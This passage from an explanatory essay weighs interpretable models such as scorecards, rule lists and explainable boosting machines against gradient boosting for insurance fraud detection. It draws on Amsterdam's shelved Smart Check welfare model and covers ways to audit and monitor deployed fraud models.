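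The Rashomon argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the second premise has to be tested on each data set. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the result doesn't show that three rules can match gradient boosting.

Some evidence of fraud is in photographs and text rather than tables. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, but she describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, and it is about as accurate as ordinary networks. This method may not work as well on photographs of dented cars. A scorecard can't use a customer's description of an accident directly, so someone has to turn the text into features first. If a language model does this, for instance by recording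 whether the description contradicts the photographs, people can still read the scorecard but can't see how the model produced that input.

The evidence on networks is mixed. Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection*, used data from the insurer Allianz on Belgian companies and their administrators to predict underwriting fraud, which means deceiving an insurer to get cover or a lower premium. Adding features of connected companies and people to gradient boosting raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.38 to 0.46 for administrators, but only from 0.75 to 0.77 for companies. The administrators' own records contained only an age category and gender, so there was more information to gain from the network.

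In a public data set on healthcare providers, adding network information didn't improve gradient boosting. The model scored 0.67 with four ordinary features (the number of claims, the average and spread of the amounts paid, and the number of patients) and 0.65 with the network information as well.

Studies of online payments conflict too. Uddin and Aziz report a score of 0.63 for a neural network that uses links between payments and 0.47 for XGBoost. *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) found that gradient boosting ranked payments from the same data better than that type of network did.

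An insurer can also use network features in a simple model, as Óskarsdóttir and colleagues did with logistic regression. A handler can check some of these features, such as "the garage appears in two fraud cases", but not a suspicion score that an algorithm has spread through millions of links.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a vendor can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Her answer to the objection that people will game a model they can read is less convincing. She argues that a well-designed score can't be gamed, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This doesn't carry over to fraud, since a fraudster can report an invented theft on time to look less suspicious without making the claim any more honest.

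### How readable models produce a score

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and converts the total into a probability. One of Rudin's examples has five items on age and earlier arrests, each worth 1 or −1 points. A total of 0 means a 27% risk of arrest within three years of release, and a total of 4 means 95%.

The bicycle claim shows how this could work in insurance. Suppose a scorecard gives two points for a late report and two for a missing police report, then converts the total, s, into a score of 1/(1 + e⁴⁻ˢ). A claim scores 0.02 with neither sign, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. The original model gave 0.02 with neither, 0.10 or 0.12 with one, depending on which, and 0.40 with both. The scorecard comes close even though it has no term for the interaction between the signs, because the formula makes the second two points raise the score more than the first two.

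An analyst could set a scorecard's points by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin warns that this tends to give inaccurate models. Her preferred algorithm, RiskSLIM, searches whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the points that minimise the model's error plus a penalty for each feature used. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds scorecards with gradient boosting instead. On classification tasks, its scorecards had 60% fewer rules on average than those from an older method, AutoScore, with competitive accuracy.

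A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the insurer applies in order:

1. If the invoice appears in another customer's claim, flag the claim.
2. Otherwise, if the customer reported late and has no police report, flag it.
3. Otherwise, don't flag it.

Each rule applies only to claims that no earlier rule has matched, so a reader needs to know the first nineteen rules to understand the twentieth.

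CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule list, minimises the share of misclassified cases plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. That setting would fail for an insurer with 1% fraud. A list with no rules would treat every claim as legitimate and misclassify only 1% of them, so even a rule that caught every fraud without a false positive would only offset its own penalty. The insurer has to choose a smaller λ or give missed frauds more weight than false positives.

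An explainable boosting machine (EBM) draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, give the formula

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of features. For fraud classification, g is usually the conversion that logistic regression uses. The training algorithm adjusts each feature's curve in turn, in small steps.

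An EBM could reproduce the bicycle model exactly. It would start at −3.89, add 1.90 for the late report and 1.69 for the missing police report, and subtract 0.11 because the two occur together. The total is −0.41, which converts to a score of 0.40. A chart of these numbers shows the terms the model adds, so the insurer doesn't need SHAP to explain the score.

Delcaillau and colleagues distinguish between models that a person can work through in full, such as a short rule list, and models whose parts a person can read one at a time. An EBM is the second kind, and one with 50 curves and 20 grids takes patience to read. Correlated features also remain a problem. If late reports always come with late invoices, training can put the whole 1.90 on either curve or split it between them.

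Reading a model's parts can still expose a dangerous pattern. Delcaillau and colleagues cite a medical model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a doctor who gave them less care because of the model would have endangered them.

### Accuracy on fraud data

The most relevant comparison is *Comparison of Tree-Based Learning Methods for Fraud Detection in Motor Insurance* by Suda, Caruana and Grima (2025), who trained several models on 159,045 claims from an anonymous insurer, 2% of them fraudulent. More comparisons use payment data. Fazel and colleagues used card payments, while Uddin and Aziz used the same file of online payments as *Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection via Hybrid Explainable Boosting Machines with Concept–Raw Fusion* (2026).

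| Data | Measure | Simpler model | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor claims (Suda and colleagues) | AUC | Decision tree, 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Card payments (Fazel and colleagues) | AUC | EBM, 0.983 | 0.977 |
| Online payments (*Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection*) | Area under precision-recall curve | EBM, 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Online payments (Uddin and Aziz) | Area under precision-recall curve | Logistic regression, 0.17 | 0.47 |

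In the motor data, gradient boosting caught 83% of the frauds and the single tree only 23%. Much of this gap arose because gradient boosting flagged about 22% of all claims, while the tree flagged about 4%. Precision was 8% for gradient boosting and roughly 10% for the tree. Their AUCs, which don't depend on the threshold, differed by only 0.03. But the tree may not be easy to read, since Suda and colleagues allowed up to nine questions in a row, enough for 512 final groups.

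The EBM's small lead on card payments is weak evidence for interpretable models, because Fazel and colleagues gave every model the 18 features that the EBM had ranked highest. Most of the features are also anonymous mixtures of the original data. The largest contribution to one fraudulent payment's score came from "feature_0014", which an investigator can't check.

On the online payments, the EBM's area was 0.41 and XGBoost's was 0.49, so the EBM's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was about eight percentage points lower. The test used payments made after the training period, as an insurer's test should. However, the EBM had 71 features and no pairs, while XGBoost had 154 features, so a fuller EBM might have done better. An EBM limited to 63 features with a clear meaning, such as whether a device was new to the customer, had an area of only 0.19. Adding eight of the file's anonymous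 fields raised it to 0.41, so much of the accuracy came from fields that nobody outside the company can interpret.

Research outside fraud detection is more favourable to simpler models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* compared seven additive models, the family that includes EBMs, with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. It disputes the claim that only black-box models can be accurate. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025), Krupová, Rachdi and Guibert tested EBMs on car insurance pricing. The EBMs performed almost as well as XGBoost, according to the insurance blog Burning Cost (2026). Pricing differs from fraud detection, however, because every policy has a known claims record, whereas most frauds have no label.

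These results support Rudin's weaker proposal more than they support a general rule. An insurer can train a scorecard or an EBM alongside its boosted model, test both on later claims, and decide whether the difference in performance justifies using a model that nobody can read.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose an EBM from the start. Its model, Smart Check, screened welfare applications rather than insurance claims, to find those that warranted investigation for fraud or honest mistakes. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city wanted to bother fewer residents with investigations and keep welfare affordable.

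Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on its data. The EBM used 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

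Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged. In the city's main fairness test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

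To correct this, the city reweighted the training cases. Among cases labelled investigation worthy, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among the remaining cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city then piloted the model on all incoming applications in the summer of 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Chance may explain part of such a gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men from equally large groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

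Accounts of the pilot's other results differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method but couldn't determine whether the model discriminated. When the city reran the analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce some of its own earlier figures, so neither account is certain.

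Amsterdam shelved the model in November 2023. City officials had followed the recommended practices but still found the model neither fair nor effective enough, according to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

The 15 curves could show officials how each feature moved the score, but not whether caseworkers had labelled past cases correctly or whom the model would wrongly flag in a new group of applicants. A boosted model trained on the same labels would have had the same problems, so the case isn't evidence against EBMs. The city discovered the problems by checking outcomes, which it would have had to do with any model.

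### Random audits of unflagged claims

To estimate how much fraud its model misses, an insurer has to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. In the earlier portfolio of 100,000 claims, the model caught 700 frauds and left 94,350 claims unflagged, of which 300, or about 0.3%, were fraudulent. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged claims would find about three frauds on average, and about one such audit in twenty would find none.

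Suppose the audit finds three frauds. The 95% confidence interval for the share of fraud among unflagged claims then runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or about 60 to 820 missed frauds. The model could be catching anywhere from 46% to 92% of all fraud. The insurer would have to audit about 12,000 claims to estimate the share of missed fraud to within a third of its true value.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more fraud for the same effort. Suppose 200 of the 300 missed frauds are among the 10,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores. Auditing 500 of these and 500 of the rest would find about 11 frauds instead of three, which provides more examples for training the next model. The estimate of total missed frauds improves only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large group with low scores.

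Nearly everyone in a random audit is honest, so the insurer should keep the checks light and pay the claims without waiting for the result. Investigators may look less hard at claims they expect to be honest, so the insurer should also mix the sampled claims with flagged ones and not tell investigators which are which. The audit will still miss any fraud that a light check can't detect.

### Shadow runs

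In a shadow run, a new model scores incoming claims while the insurer continues to act on the old one, so nobody is harmed if the new model is bad. Amsterdam's first test was similar but used past applications.

Only the claims on which two models disagree help to compare them. Suppose an insurer's old and new models each flag 500 claims in a month, 300 of them in common. The insurer routinely investigates the 200 that only the old model flagged, but it won't have outcomes for the 200 that only the new model flagged unless it investigates those too. If it finds 40 frauds in the first group and 50 in the second, the new model looks better. But a difference of ten could easily be due to chance, so the insurer would need several more months of data.

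A shadow run also can't show how claim handlers will react to the new flags, or whether fraudsters will adapt. Amsterdam's live pilot gave different results from its earlier test, so an insurer should introduce a new model gradually even after a good shadow run.

### Confirmed flags and appeals

Once a model is in use, the insurer can track the share of flags that investigators confirm. With 500 flags a quarter and a precision of 12%, it should expect about 60 confirmed frauds, though the number will usually vary between 46 and 74 by chance. A number below 46 is a reason to look for a change in the claims or a fault in the data. A number above 74 can also be a bad sign, because investigators may have started to accept weaker evidence.

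Attributions are useful here for sorting flags by the feature that contributed most. If investigators confirm 20% of the flags that rest mainly on a repeated invoice but only 3% of those that rest mainly on a late report, the insurer knows to re-examine late reporting. It can reduce the points for late reporting directly in a scorecard and test the result, but with boosted trees it has to retrain the model and check what else has changed.

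Appeals reveal mistakes that the insurer's staff missed, but few people appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 200 claims for fraud, 20 claimants appeal, and the insurer reverses 8 of the refusals. At least 4% of the refusals were wrong. The 40% success rate doesn't apply to the other 180 claimants, who may have been guilty, or honest but unable to afford a lawyer. An independent reviewer could re-examine a random sample of their files to estimate how many were wrongly refused.

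If an insurer delays a claim but eventually pays it, the customer has no refusal to appeal. To measure the harm to these customers, the insurer has to record how long each flagged customer waited and whether the investigation found anything.
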